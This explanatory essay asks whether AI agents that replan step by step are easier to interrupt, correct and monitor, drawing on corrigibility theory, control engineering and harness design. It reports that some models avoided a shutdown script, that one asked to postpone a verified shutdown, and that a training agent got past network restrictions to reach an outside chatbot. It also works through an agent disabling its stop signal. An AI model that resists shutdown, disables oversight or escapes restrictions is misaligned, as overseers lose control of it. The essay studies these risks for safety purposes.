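# Short-horizon replanning: are agents that plan one step at a time easier to interrupt, correct and monitor?

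## Agents, plans and what it means to correct an agent

In short-horizon replanning, an artificial agent chooses only its next action, or its next few, observes the result, and plans again. Chess programs, for example, search several moves ahead, play one move, and search again after the opponent replies. Engineers like the method because long plans tend to go wrong partway. It also interests people who work on AI safety, some of whom expect that an agent with a short horizon would be easier to stop, redirect and oversee. The term "short horizon" is imprecise, however, because an agent can replan often and still pursue a distant goal, as a chess program does when it replans after every move to win the game.

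### Steps, rewards and values

An agent is a program that chooses actions based on what it observes. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent issues a command, gets back output or an error from the servers, and then issues another command. A step is one decision together with the response to it.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything about the past that affects what can happen next, such as which tables the agent has copied, whether a backup exists, and whether the company's website is still writing to the old database. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the step against the goal. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, which depends partly on chance. The agent's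 policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model that reads the session so far and produces the next command is a policy in this sense, regardless of how it works internally.

Rewards often come late. A backup takes an hour and moves no records, yet skipping it would be foolish. Designers therefore usually have the agent maximise a sum over present and future rewards,

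$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its size, and one fifty steps away for about half a percent. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the same two rewards keep about 90% and 60%. At $\gamma = 0$ nothing beyond the present step counts at all, and Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal of that kind myopic.

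The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted sum that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from there. It obeys a simple recursion,

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

so that a single number, the value of the next state, stands in for everything that comes after it. Suppose the migrating agent earns 100 for the step that puts the new database into service and 0 for every other step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state ten steps before the rewarded one has a value of about 35, and a state one step before it has a value of 90. The nearer the agent is to finishing, the more it stands to lose. With $\gamma = 0$ every state before the last is worth nothing, and the agent has no reason to make a backup rather than sit idle.

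### Plans and replanning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. According to Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, agents need to plan because goals usually take more than one step, so the right action now depends on what the agent will do later.

An agent replans when it discards or revises its current plan in light of its latest observation. The migrating agent, for example, might first plan to back up the old database, create tables in the new one, copy the records across in twenty batches, compare the record counts, point the website at the new database and delete the old one. The first two steps succeed, but the sixth batch fails because some of the old records contain dates in a format that the new database rejects. The agent discards the rest of its plan and makes another, which converts the dates before copying the remaining batches.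 Later it notices that customers have placed orders since the first batch was copied, so its next plan adds a catch-up copy before the website switches over.

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Automated Planning and Acting*, compare several procedures that differ in how often an agent replans. In the simplest, the agent makes a plan, carries out only the first action and then plans again. This suits an environment that keeps changing, but the agent has to wait for the planner every time, even when its predictions were accurate. In another, the agent follows its plan until the plan runs out or a simulation predicts trouble. This requires less planning, but an agent often cannot tell whether it needs a new plan without making one, so it may find a problem too late to fix it easily. In their example, a robot is on its way to fetch something when someone puts a different object on it. Because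 the robot can still drive to its destination, it detects no problem and carries the unwanted object all the way there without considering whether to put it down first. A compromise is to plan and act in parallel, always taking the next action from the newest plan available.

None of these procedures determines how far ahead each plan reaches. The agent doing the migration, for example, can replan after every command and still include deleting the old database in each new plan.

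### Interrupting, correcting, monitoring

While the agent runs, the engineer may want to interrupt, correct or monitor it. Interrupting it means making it stop or pause, for instance because the website has become very slow and the copying should wait until the evening. Correcting it means changing its instructions or its goal, such as telling it to keep the old database for a year instead of deleting it. Monitoring it means understanding what it is doing in time to act, so that the engineer spots the delete command before it runs.

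An agent can be easy to interrupt but hard to correct. It might halt at the first signal, then resume the same mistaken plan when restarted. Another agent might accept every new instruction but be hard to monitor because nobody can follow its logs. In theory, though, interruption and correction overlap. Hudson defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor and makes the goal part of the state, so a change of goal is an event in the world that the agent's own actions can make more or less likely. On this view, a shutdown is a kind of goal update, and a goal update amounts to shutting down one agent and starting a different one.

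Among users of coding agents, monitoring and interruption are already moving in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users tended to stop approving each action and let the agent run, but they interrupted it more often when something looked odd. Approving an action is also weak evidence that the user paid attention to it or understood it. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic points out that most of those prompts probably concern harmless routine commands, so the figure does not mean that people approve dangerous ones without thinking.

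### Corrigibility

The term for an agent that goes along with outside correction is "corrigible". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four requirements for it:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
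4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, which means that any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

The second requirement protects monitoring, since a false progress report can mislead even an engineer who is watching closely. The fourth applies to the migrating agent as soon as it launches a background script to copy records overnight. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that when people shut down an agent, the helpers it has created may not receive the shutdown instruction.

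Researchers define corrigibility differently. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. For a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues also require that the agent not press the button itself or provoke anyone else into pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops that condition, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

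### Why an agent might resist

Ordinary goal-seeking may be enough to make an agent resist shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose the migrating agent expects a reward of 100 for finishing the job and nothing if the engineer stops it first, and puts the chance of a stop at 20%. Ignoring discounting, its expected reward is 80 if it does nothing about the stop signal. If issuing a command that disables the signal reduces the reward by 1, the agent can expect 99 by doing so. Hudson quotes Stuart Russell as saying, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Changing an agent's goal raises the same problem, because the agent does worse by its present goal if it later pursues another. Soares and colleagues stress that this holds even when the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it the other goal. Researchers call self-preservation and goal-preservation convergent instrumental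 goals because they are means to many different ends.

Thorstad thinks the argument proves less than its proponents suppose. An agent may have many final goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying switched on may help with one goal without serving the whole set. Thorstad is also unimpressed by the experiments. In the most extensive one reviewed, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. However, a plain instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of the three, and researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining to models how to comply eliminated the behaviour. Some of what looked like resistance may have been confusion about which instruction took priority.

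A newer experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of that worry. It inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of software work, drawn from three collections, and let the model under test check whether a request came from the trusted operator using a digital signature. Across 63,000 trials with seven current models, 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of responses in the three collections failed to comply. The worst single result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed the signature and still did not stop. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

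That resembles the migrating agent's calculation, but a stated reason is poor evidence of what drove a response, and on one of the three collections more than half of the non-compliant responses came with no reason. On the two collections that came from standard benchmarks, most non-compliant models issued the next command of the task without refusing, which an overseer who watches only for refusals would miss. A model can also be too ready to stop. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in data files and removed the signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Qwen obeyed none. Current models usually stop when the right person tells them to. The exceptions are small, but no task in these tests gave a model much to lose by stopping.

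Penalising an agent for resisting shutdown can lead it to prevent shutdown requests instead, as Hudson shows with a small grid world. On the way to its target, the agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and elsewhere there is a button that disables such requests. With no penalty or reward for how it responds, the agent walks straight to the target and ignores any request. If the designer penalises refusals, the best policy is to make a detour and press the button first. If the designer rewards acceptance instead, the agent does best by going back to trigger requests on purpose. The designer can penalise pressing the button too, but only in a world small enough to list every such trick in advance. Soares and colleagues similarly argue that penalties for deception give an agent reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition does not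 cover. They would rather have a system with no incentive to resist than one that would resist if it could.

### The appeal of a short horizon

Short-sightedness looks like a way to get that. The Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, has an entry on myopia that describes an agent concerned only with how best to answer the current question, and suggests that such an agent might lack instrumental incentives. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's argument that very capable AI need not be an agent with a goal, and add that doing without goal-driven agents that make long-term plans may avoid some safety concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave myopia as his example when he invited readers to propose principles of corrigibility in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*.

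The agent described earlier could give up 1 unit of reward now to disable its stop signal and gain an extra 20 in expectation later. If $\gamma$ is 0, the later 20 doesn't count, so the agent has no reason to give up the 1. It also has no reason to guard its present goal against change or write a misleading log entry, since these too lose something now and help only later. If the agent also plans afresh at every step, a new instruction goes straight into the next plan and doesn't have to compete with a half-finished one. On this view, the overseer also has less to do, because they can judge one action at a time without worrying that it secretly prepares for a later stage.

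## Four different things called a short horizon

The case for short-sighted agents combines two changes to an agent. Setting the discount factor to zero removes later rewards from its goal, and replanning at every step changes how often it works out how to pursue that goal. An engineer can make either change without the other. People also use "horizon" for how far ahead an agent searches and for how its developers trained it, so the word has four meanings.

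### Commitment, lookahead, concern and training

The commitment length, $k$, is the number of steps an agent takes before it reconsiders its plan. For example, many robots now run on models that output a whole sequence of movements at once. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) calls the length of that sequence the prediction horizon, and the number of movements the robot makes before replanning the execution horizon, which is often much shorter. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) describes the execution horizon as an "open-loop commitment window", where "open-loop" means acting without using new observations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that safety checks and small local corrections may continue during the window, but new observations don't change the planned sequence unless something interrupts the robot or makes it replan.

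The lookahead depth, $n$, is the number of future steps an agent simulates when it chooses an action. A chess program that examines lines twenty moves long has $n = 20$, even though it plays only one move before searching again. A robot's prediction horizon is similar to $n$ but not identical, because a robot trained to imitate people can output fifty movements without simulating their effects.

The span of concern, $H$, is the number of steps, counting the present one, that matter at all to the agent's goal. Discounting usually makes concern fade gradually, so $H$ has no sharp cutoff unless the designer sets one. At $\gamma = 0$, only the present step matters, so $H = 1$. Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, call such agents "time-limited myopic". They give the example of an agent that aims to imitate a human and would never imitate badly now to make its job easier later.

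The training horizon, $T$, is the number of steps, again counting the present one, whose rewards developers use to reinforce an action during training. If $T = 1$, training makes an action more likely only if it earns a reward immediately. With $T = 50$, a backup at the start of a database migration can get credit for a successful switchover 49 steps later. Unlike the other three quantities, which describe the agent as it runs, $T$ describes how it was trained.

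These quantities come in very different combinations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, has $k = 1$ and a large $n$. Its objective extends to the end of the game, and it trained by playing full games against itself.

A fixed script that copies twenty batches of records overnight is nearly the reverse. It has $k = 20$ and no lookahead, and $H$ and $T$ don't apply because it has no goal and no training. Its author may have planned the whole job, but the script only issues one command after another. Anyone can read the script in advance to see what it will do, but it may be awkward to stop if the author didn't include a check for stop requests.

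Suppose a chatbot's developers had people rate each reply on its own and reinforced the model on those ratings alone. Then $T = 1$, and if we count a reply as one step, $k = 1$ too, because the chatbot reads the user's next message before writing more. These values don't determine $H$. The chatbot may have learned only what a good answer looks like. But if the raters favoured advice that would serve the user well months later, it may have learned to weigh those later effects.

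TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, combines a shallow search with a long span of concern. According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024), it searches only one or two moves ahead because the dice multiply the possible continuations so quickly. It still plays to win the game, because a neural network scores the positions at the end of the search by how the rest of the game is likely to go.

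### Why replanning alone changes no incentives

The migrating agent's choice about its stop signal can also be spread over three steps, still without discounting. At the first step, the agent either keeps copying or gives up 1 unit of reward to disable the signal. The 20% chance of a stop comes at the second step, and the reward of 100 for finishing at the third.

An agent can find the best policy by working backwards:

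1. At the last step, a running agent can expect 100 and a stopped one 0.
2. At the second step, an agent with a working signal can expect $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 0 = 80$. An agent that has disabled the signal can expect 100.
3. At the first step, carrying on is worth $0 + 80 = 80$, and disabling the signal is worth $-1 + 100 = 99$.

The best policy is to disable the signal and then finish the job. One agent could work this out at the start and follow the plan without reconsidering. Another could take the first action, discard the plan and replan from the new situation. Finishing the job would still be worth 100 and nothing else would be worth more, so it would carry on. Both agents disable the signal at the first step for the same reason. The replanning agent knows that it will replan later, but it correctly predicts that it will still choose to finish the job.

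Richard Bellman's principle of optimality states the general rule: whatever state the first action leads to, the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal from that state. In symbols, the best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies

$$V^*(s_t) = \max_{a_t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

This is the recursion for a fixed policy's value, except that the agent now picks the best action at each step. Atanasov's *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm* gives the intuition as a proof by contradiction. Suppose that from some state the agent might reach, a different continuation would do better than the one in its policy. Switching to that continuation would improve the total without changing anything before that state, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

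So an agent that replans at every step takes the same actions as one that commits to the best policy, apart from ties between equally good actions. This holds only if both agents can find the best policy and their model of the world is correct. If the model is wrong, the replanning agent can respond to surprises that the original policy handles badly, such as old records with dates that the new database rejects. It then acts differently, but only because it has found a better way to reach the same goal.

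The agent's preferences must also be consistent over time. A constant discount factor guarantees this. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent prefers 100 at step ten to 105 at step eleven, because the later reward is worth only 94.5 at step ten. When step ten arrives, the agent still prefers the 100. A moving window, where the agent counts only rewards within a fixed number of steps from the present, can break this consistency, because rewards that an earlier plan ignored enter the window as the agent moves forward.

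When replanning and committing lead to the same actions, the main reason to replan is that a full policy is enormous. In Atanasov's example with ten states, ten actions and four steps, there are $10^4$ fixed sequences of actions but $10^{31}$ policies. Working backwards finds the best policy with only 310 comparisons, but it still means considering every state, and a real database migration has far too many. Replanning saves computation because the agent works out what to do only in the situations it actually meets. It also helps the agent cope with errors in the model, and neither benefit requires the agent to care less about the future.

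### Committing to a fixed sequence

Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a policy can include instructions such as "if the sixth batch fails, convert the dates". Committing to a fixed sequence therefore does make a difference, except in a world without chance. As DTU Compute's *Lecture 2 handout* (2025) explains, an agent in such a world can calculate exactly where its actions will take it, so it gains nothing by putting off a choice.

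When outcomes depend on chance, being able to react can help a lot. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* illustrates this with a two-game chess match where a player chooses a style for each game. Timid play usually draws and otherwise loses, while bold play either wins or loses. If the match is tied after two games, the next game that isn't drawn decides it, so the player has to play boldly.

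Suppose timid play draws 90% of the time and bold play wins 45% of the time. The best policy is to play timidly only when ahead. There are three ways for it to win the match:

- The player wins the first game and draws the second, with probability $0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.405$.
- The player wins the first, loses the second and wins the tie-break, with probability $0.45 \times 0.1 \times 0.45 \approx 0.020$.
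- The player loses the first, wins the second and wins the tie-break, with probability $0.55 \times 0.45 \times 0.45 \approx 0.111$.

The player's total chance of winning the match is about 53.7%, even though the player is the underdog in every game. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* gives the same figure. A player who has to choose both styles in advance has at most a 42.5% chance.

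The gap of 11 percentage points comes from using the result of the first game, and it doesn't matter when the player decides how to use it. A player who writes "bold, then timid if ahead, otherwise bold" on a card before the match does exactly as well as one who thinks again between games. All of these players, including the one who must follow a fixed sequence, are trying to win the match.

Committing to a fixed plan doesn't remove the incentive to resist a stop either. In the migration example, the sequence "disable the signal, copy, switch over" earns the same 99 as the best policy, because nothing the agent could learn along the way would change its next action. Where reacting does help, a replanning agent can expect more from its remaining steps than an agent that can't react, so it loses more if someone stops it.

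*Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* describes an agent that is penalized each time it senses its surroundings. Such an agent may do better by taking several actions between observations. A large $k$ can therefore be a sensible way to reduce sensing, and doesn't show that an agent has an especially distant goal.

### Receding-horizon control

Engineers have long combined a small $k$ with a larger $n$. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, a controller plans $n$ steps, carries out the first, discards the rest and plans again from wherever it ends up. Bertsekas traces the idea to the 1960s and 1970s and notes its early use in chemical processing. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that these controllers generally do best when they replan as fast as they can, although robots trained by imitation often do better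 when they commit to a plan for somewhat longer.

Suppose a balancing robot's tilt doubles at every step unless its motor pushes back. A tilt of $x$ and a push of $u$ lead to a tilt of $2x + u$ at the next step, where a negative $u$ pushes against the tilt. Each step adds a penalty of $x^2$ for leaning and $u^2$ for using the motor. This is a simple case of a problem that Bertsekas analyses. The controller replans at every step, so $k = 1$ throughout, and for now it ignores everything beyond the steps it simulates.

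| Lookahead depth $n$ | Push against a tilt of 1 | Tilt at the next step |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Unlimited | about 1.62 | about 0.38 |

With $n = 1$ the controller does nothing, because a push is penalized immediately but reduces the tilt only at the next step, which the plan doesn't cover. It makes the same choice each time it replans, so the tilt goes from 1 to 2 to 4 until the robot falls over. Replanning more often wouldn't help, because every plan would still leave out the benefit of pushing.

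With $n = 2$ the controller minimises $u^2 + (2x + u)^2$, plus a term for the present tilt, which it can't affect. The minimum is at $u = -x$, which keeps the tilt constant. With $n = 3$ the tilt halves at each step, and with $n = 4$ the controller is already close to the best possible.

Lookahead and concern are linked in this example. A controller that looks $n$ steps ahead, and has nothing to represent later steps, takes only those $n$ steps into account, whatever its designers wanted it to achieve.

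### How a terminal value brings back the long run

Most designs don't ignore what lies beyond the search. They add a terminal value, an estimate of everything that would follow, to the end of the lookahead. In control problems it is usually a cost. Suppose the balancing robot's controller looks only one step ahead but adds four times the square of the next tilt:

$$x^2 + u^2 + 4(2x + u)^2$$

The best push is now $u = -1.6x$, the same as in the four-step search. The number 4 is the total penalty over three more well-chosen steps from a tilt of 1, so the one-step search accounts for those steps without searching through them. Bertsekas shows that a search of any depth is equivalent to a one-step search whose terminal value is the best achievable result over the remaining steps.

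The same thing happens with the migrating agent if it searches one step ahead and uses terminal values of 80 for a state in which the stop signal works and 100 for a state in which it doesn't. Carrying on scores $0 + 80 = 80$ and disabling the signal scores $-1 + 100 = 99$, so the agent disables the signal, although its search never reaches the engineer's decision or the end of the job. Without the terminal values, the scores are 0 for carrying on and $-1$ for disabling the signal, so the agent leaves it alone. An agent with $n = 1$ can thus have just as strong a reason to resist as an agent that simulates the entire migration, unless its span of concern is also short.

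A terminal value also leaves an overseer less to inspect. A long search produces a sequence of predicted steps, but here the overseer sees only one command and two numbers, and can't tell from the numbers why one is 100 and the other 80.

A designer can get terminal values from a simple formula or by solving an easier version of the problem. A controller can also simulate to the end using a default policy and record the result. Researchers call this method rollout, and Gerald Tesauro added it to TD-Gammon in 1996. AlphaZero gets its terminal values from a neural network that DeepMind trained on a very large amount of chess data. Training with a long horizon can build information about distant results into such values, which even a very short search can then use.

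Bertsekas credits AlphaZero's strength mainly to its long lookahead, which corrects errors in the network's estimates. With a finite number of states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a long enough search chooses optimally however bad the value estimate at the end of the search is. Designers can therefore search deeper or improve the estimate without changing the goal.

### The same words in different fields

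Researchers who work on language-model agents often use "planning horizon" to mean something close to $k$. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of steps an agent plans before it acts. One example question in the paper is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A "full-horizon" agent writes out all the lookups and the final comparison before it starts. A "single-step" agent makes one lookup, reads the result and then chooses the next.

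This definition changes $k$ and $n$ together. The single-step agent plans one step and takes it, whereas a chess program plans many and takes one. The definition does not change $H$, since the single-step and full-horizon agents try to answer the same question. Otani and colleagues also point out that if the full-horizon agent replans after a failure, it uses the same record of actions and results that the single-step agent would have at that point. The two agents differ in when they use that record.

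People who write about AI alignment usually mean the span of concern when they call an agent short-sighted or myopic. But "short-horizon agent" might describe either a language model that calls one tool at a time while working on a month-long project, or an agent that doesn't care what happens after its current reply. Only the second has no reason to protect its future. Notation doesn't reliably show which meaning is intended either, since robotics papers often write $H$ for the number of movements in a predicted sequence.

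METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" differently, as a measure of ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model could finish a day's work by choosing one command at a time, and you couldn't tell from its score how far ahead it simulated or what it cared about.

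The table below sets out how each quantity might plausibly affect oversight if the others stay fixed.

| Quantity | Interruption | Correction | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment length, $k$ | A small $k$ shortens the wait before the agent considers a stop request, unless a separate mechanism can halt it at once. | A small $k$ lets new instructions enter the plan sooner, but gives the agent no reason to welcome them. | A small $k$ gives more points at which to check. A large $k$ can give the overseer a whole plan to read first. |
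| Lookahead depth, $n$ | A small $n$ may keep the agent from finding elaborate ways to avoid a stop. A terminal value can still favour simple ones. | A small $n$ may likewise hide ways to protect the present goal from change. | A large $n$ can leave a longer plan to inspect, if people can read it. |
| Span of concern, $H$ | A small $H$ removes the reason to give up something now to stay running later. | A small $H$ removes the reason to protect the present goal for the sake of later rewards. | A small $H$ removes the reason to mislead an overseer now for a later advantage. |
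| Training horizon, $T$ | $T$ matters through what the agent learns to do and care about. A small $T$ doesn't guarantee a small $H$. | The same applies to accepting new goals. | A small $T$ tells an overseer how developers assigned rewards, but not how far ahead the agent plans. |

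## Stopping and redirecting an agent between steps

An agent that never resists a stop request can still take time to react to one, and the delay depends partly on its commitment length, $k$. Whether a short-sighted agent would have a reason to resist is a separate question, so we assume for now that the agent does what the engineer asks as soon as it reads the request.

### Outside stops and obeyed stops

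The engineer can stop the migrating agent in two ways. An outside stop, such as cutting the power, killing the program or blocking the model's output, doesn't need the agent's cooperation. An obeyed stop is a request the agent must read and act on, such as "pause until this evening". A longer commitment delays only obeyed stops, because the agent doesn't read new messages while it carries out a committed plan.

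*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent obeys a message telling it to halt. The agent runs a routine health check on a server, and the message appears in the output of its first or second command. The agent counts as having stopped only if it issues no further commands. An agent that sent all its commands in one batch would read the message only after they had run.

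The harness, the program that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results, can check for a stop request before it starts each command, even if the model wrote thirty commands in advance. The model doesn't need to read the request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares checking once per step with checking before every command and every new request to the model. The first adds little overhead but can let a command run after a stop request, which the second prevents. With a good harness, a large $k$ need not delay a stop, but it still delays a change of direction, because only the planner can turn a new instruction into a new plan.

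### How long a request waits

Suppose each step takes $s$ seconds, the agent reads messages only between blocks of $k$ steps, and a request arrives at a random moment. The agent reads the request after $ks/2$ seconds on average and $ks$ seconds at worst.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. The agent took 5.8 seconds to produce one click. The table uses that figure as a realistic value of $s$ and assumes that one action in ten is irreversible.

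| | $k = 1$ | $k = 30$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average wait | 2.9 s | 87 s |
| Longest wait | 5.8 s | 174 s |
| Further steps started before the agent reads the request, on average | 0 | 14.5 |
| Further steps started, at most | 0 | 29 |
| Irreversible actions among them, on average | 0 | about 1.5 |

In both columns the step already under way may also be irreversible.

Irreversible actions don't usually come at even intervals. In the database migration, the dangerous command is the last one, which deletes the old database. If the agent commits to a block of thirty commands ending with that one, a request to keep the old database is too late even if it arrives during the first command. An agent that reads its messages before every command would delete the database despite the request only if the request arrived during the delete command itself, a 1 in 30 chance if all the commands take equally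 long.

Measuring the wait in seconds can also understate how much a committed agent does before it reads a request. An agent that has already written its commands doesn't pause to think between them. If each command takes one second, the longest wait at $k = 30$ falls from 174 seconds to 30, but the agent still starts 14.5 more commands on average.

Setting $k = 1$ doesn't guarantee a short wait either. Suppose nine commands take 2 seconds each and a tenth, which copies a large table, takes 60. A request that arrives at a random moment has a 77% chance of arriving during the long command, so the average wait is about 23 seconds, even though the average command takes only 7.8 seconds.

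### Interrupting within a step

A separate program can sometimes intervene before a step ends. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* presents one called NightWatch, which watches the screen while the agent is thinking. In one example, the agent was reasoning about an alarm on a server dashboard when a second server turned red. NightWatch cancelled the reasoning, and the agent dealt with the new alarm. In a colour-matching game, the coloured squares moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce its click, and NightWatch discarded the click before it could land on the wrong square.

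A command that is already running is harder to cancel. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in one mode of a harness. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion in all three trials. If the migrating agent gets a false report like this when the sixth batch has been fully copied, it may copy the batch again and duplicate the records of every customer in it.

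*Stop Means Stop* (2026) proposes four guarantees that a framework for running agents should give about actions under its control:

1. While the agent is paused for approval, none of them runs.
2. An action that a person has rejected never runs.
3. When the agent resumes, it carries out each action at most once.
4. Once the person sees that the agent has stopped, nothing further that it did takes effect.

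The Ctrl-C example would fail the fourth. The guarantees don't include undoing what the agent has already done.

### How far an outside stop reaches

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop models in the company's research systems from outside. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Output also halts if the central system goes down. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

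An agent with 5.8-second steps could take about six more steps in 35 seconds. A cooperative agent with $k = 1$ would react to a request in less than 35 seconds, and one with $k = 30$ might take almost three minutes. But Control Room doesn't depend on the agent cooperating or understanding the request.

The effect of an outside stop also depends on where it is applied. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a stop at the model's servers, such as refusing a job's next request, leaves the agent's program running, along with any commands it has already issued. Commitment length can therefore matter for an outside stop too, if the rest of the plan can run without the model. To stop the overnight copying script, the engineer would have to kill it or cut off its access to the databases.

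The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in September 2026 where stopping an agent took much longer. During training, an OpenAI agent found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. By comparison, going from $k = 30$ to $k = 1$ in the earlier example saves less than three minutes.

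### Stopping in a safe state

Stopping an agent promptly can do harm. Suppose the agent has pointed the company's website at the new database but copied only fourteen of the twenty batches. If it stops there, customers in the other six batches can't see their orders. A self-driving car that stops halfway through a lane change may block two lanes. An agent with $k = 1$ gives the engineer many more chances to stop it, but not all of them are safe. *The Law of Stop* quotes the European Union's AI Act, which calls for a stop button or similar procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state".

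The problem is worse for robots and vehicles. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Embodied Agents* that physical agents are less able to reverse their errors than agents that use computers, partly because many physical actions cannot be undone and the world keeps changing while the agent decides.

Control engineers deal with this by requiring every short plan to end somewhere safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 72 km/h, towards a stationary lorry 52 metres ahead, and has no room to swerve. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs

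$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40$$

metres to stop. Its controller replans every half second, in which the car covers 10 metres at full speed.

A controller that checks only whether the next half second is free of collisions keeps going. The gap shrinks to 42, 32, 22, 12 and then 2 metres, and each step passes the check. With 2 metres left, no action avoids a crash. If the controller replanned more often, it would only detect this slightly sooner.

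A safer controller accepts a step only if the car could still brake to a halt afterwards. The first step leaves 42 metres between the car and the lorry, which is enough. A second step at full speed would leave 32 metres, too short to stop in, so the car starts braking instead and stops 2 metres short of the lorry.

Engineers call the set of states where a plan may end a terminal safe set, $S$. From any state in $S$, the controller must have an action that breaks no safety rule and keeps the system in $S$. A car standing still in front of the lorry meets this condition because it can stay there. If a plan of $n$ steps ends in $S$, then after the first step the controller can safely follow the remaining $n - 1$ steps and add one that stays in $S$. It can use this plan if a stop request arrives or the next search fails. The guarantee depends on the model of the world, so the car may still crash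 if its brakes are weaker than expected or the lorry reverses. Engineers therefore leave margins or plan for the worst case within stated limits.

A fail-safe trajectory applies the same idea to one manoeuvre at a time. Before each manoeuvre, the vehicle checks a complete fallback that would follow it, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder and stopping. It makes the manoeuvre only if the fallback passes the check, and otherwise it follows the last fallback that passed. On a motorway, the fallback generally shouldn't end in a traffic lane, because a stationary car there is a danger to others.

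An agent that plans only one step at a time may respond quickly to a stop command and still be dangerous to stop. The car in the example needs eight steps to brake, so its search has to look nine steps ahead to cover one more step at full speed and then all of the braking. A one-step search can also be safe, but only if someone has worked out the safe set beforehand and given the controller the rule that the car must stay at least $v^2/2a$ from the lorry. Designers of general-purpose software agents rarely have a formula like that.

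They have partial substitutes. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so stopping partway through a batch doesn't leave it half-copied. The agent can also keep a tested command that points the website back at the old database. Neither helps with an email already sent to customers.

Waiting for a safe point also takes time. If each batch takes five commands of 5.8 seconds and the agent can stop safely only between batches, the engineer may have to wait 29 seconds even at $k = 1$. If agents may ask for time to finish, a bad reason for continuing can also look like a good one. For example, Kimi K3 asked to postpone a shutdown until it had submitted its fix, and an engineer might not be able to tell whether its reason was good.

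The standard compromise in operating systems is to send a program a signal to clean up and exit, then kill it if it is still running after a fixed period. The forced stop guarantees that the program ends by a set time, although it may leave the work unfinished. Where cutting an agent off suddenly would be dangerous, the fallback has to work without the agent, just as a lift's brakes engage when the power fails.

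### Redirecting a running agent

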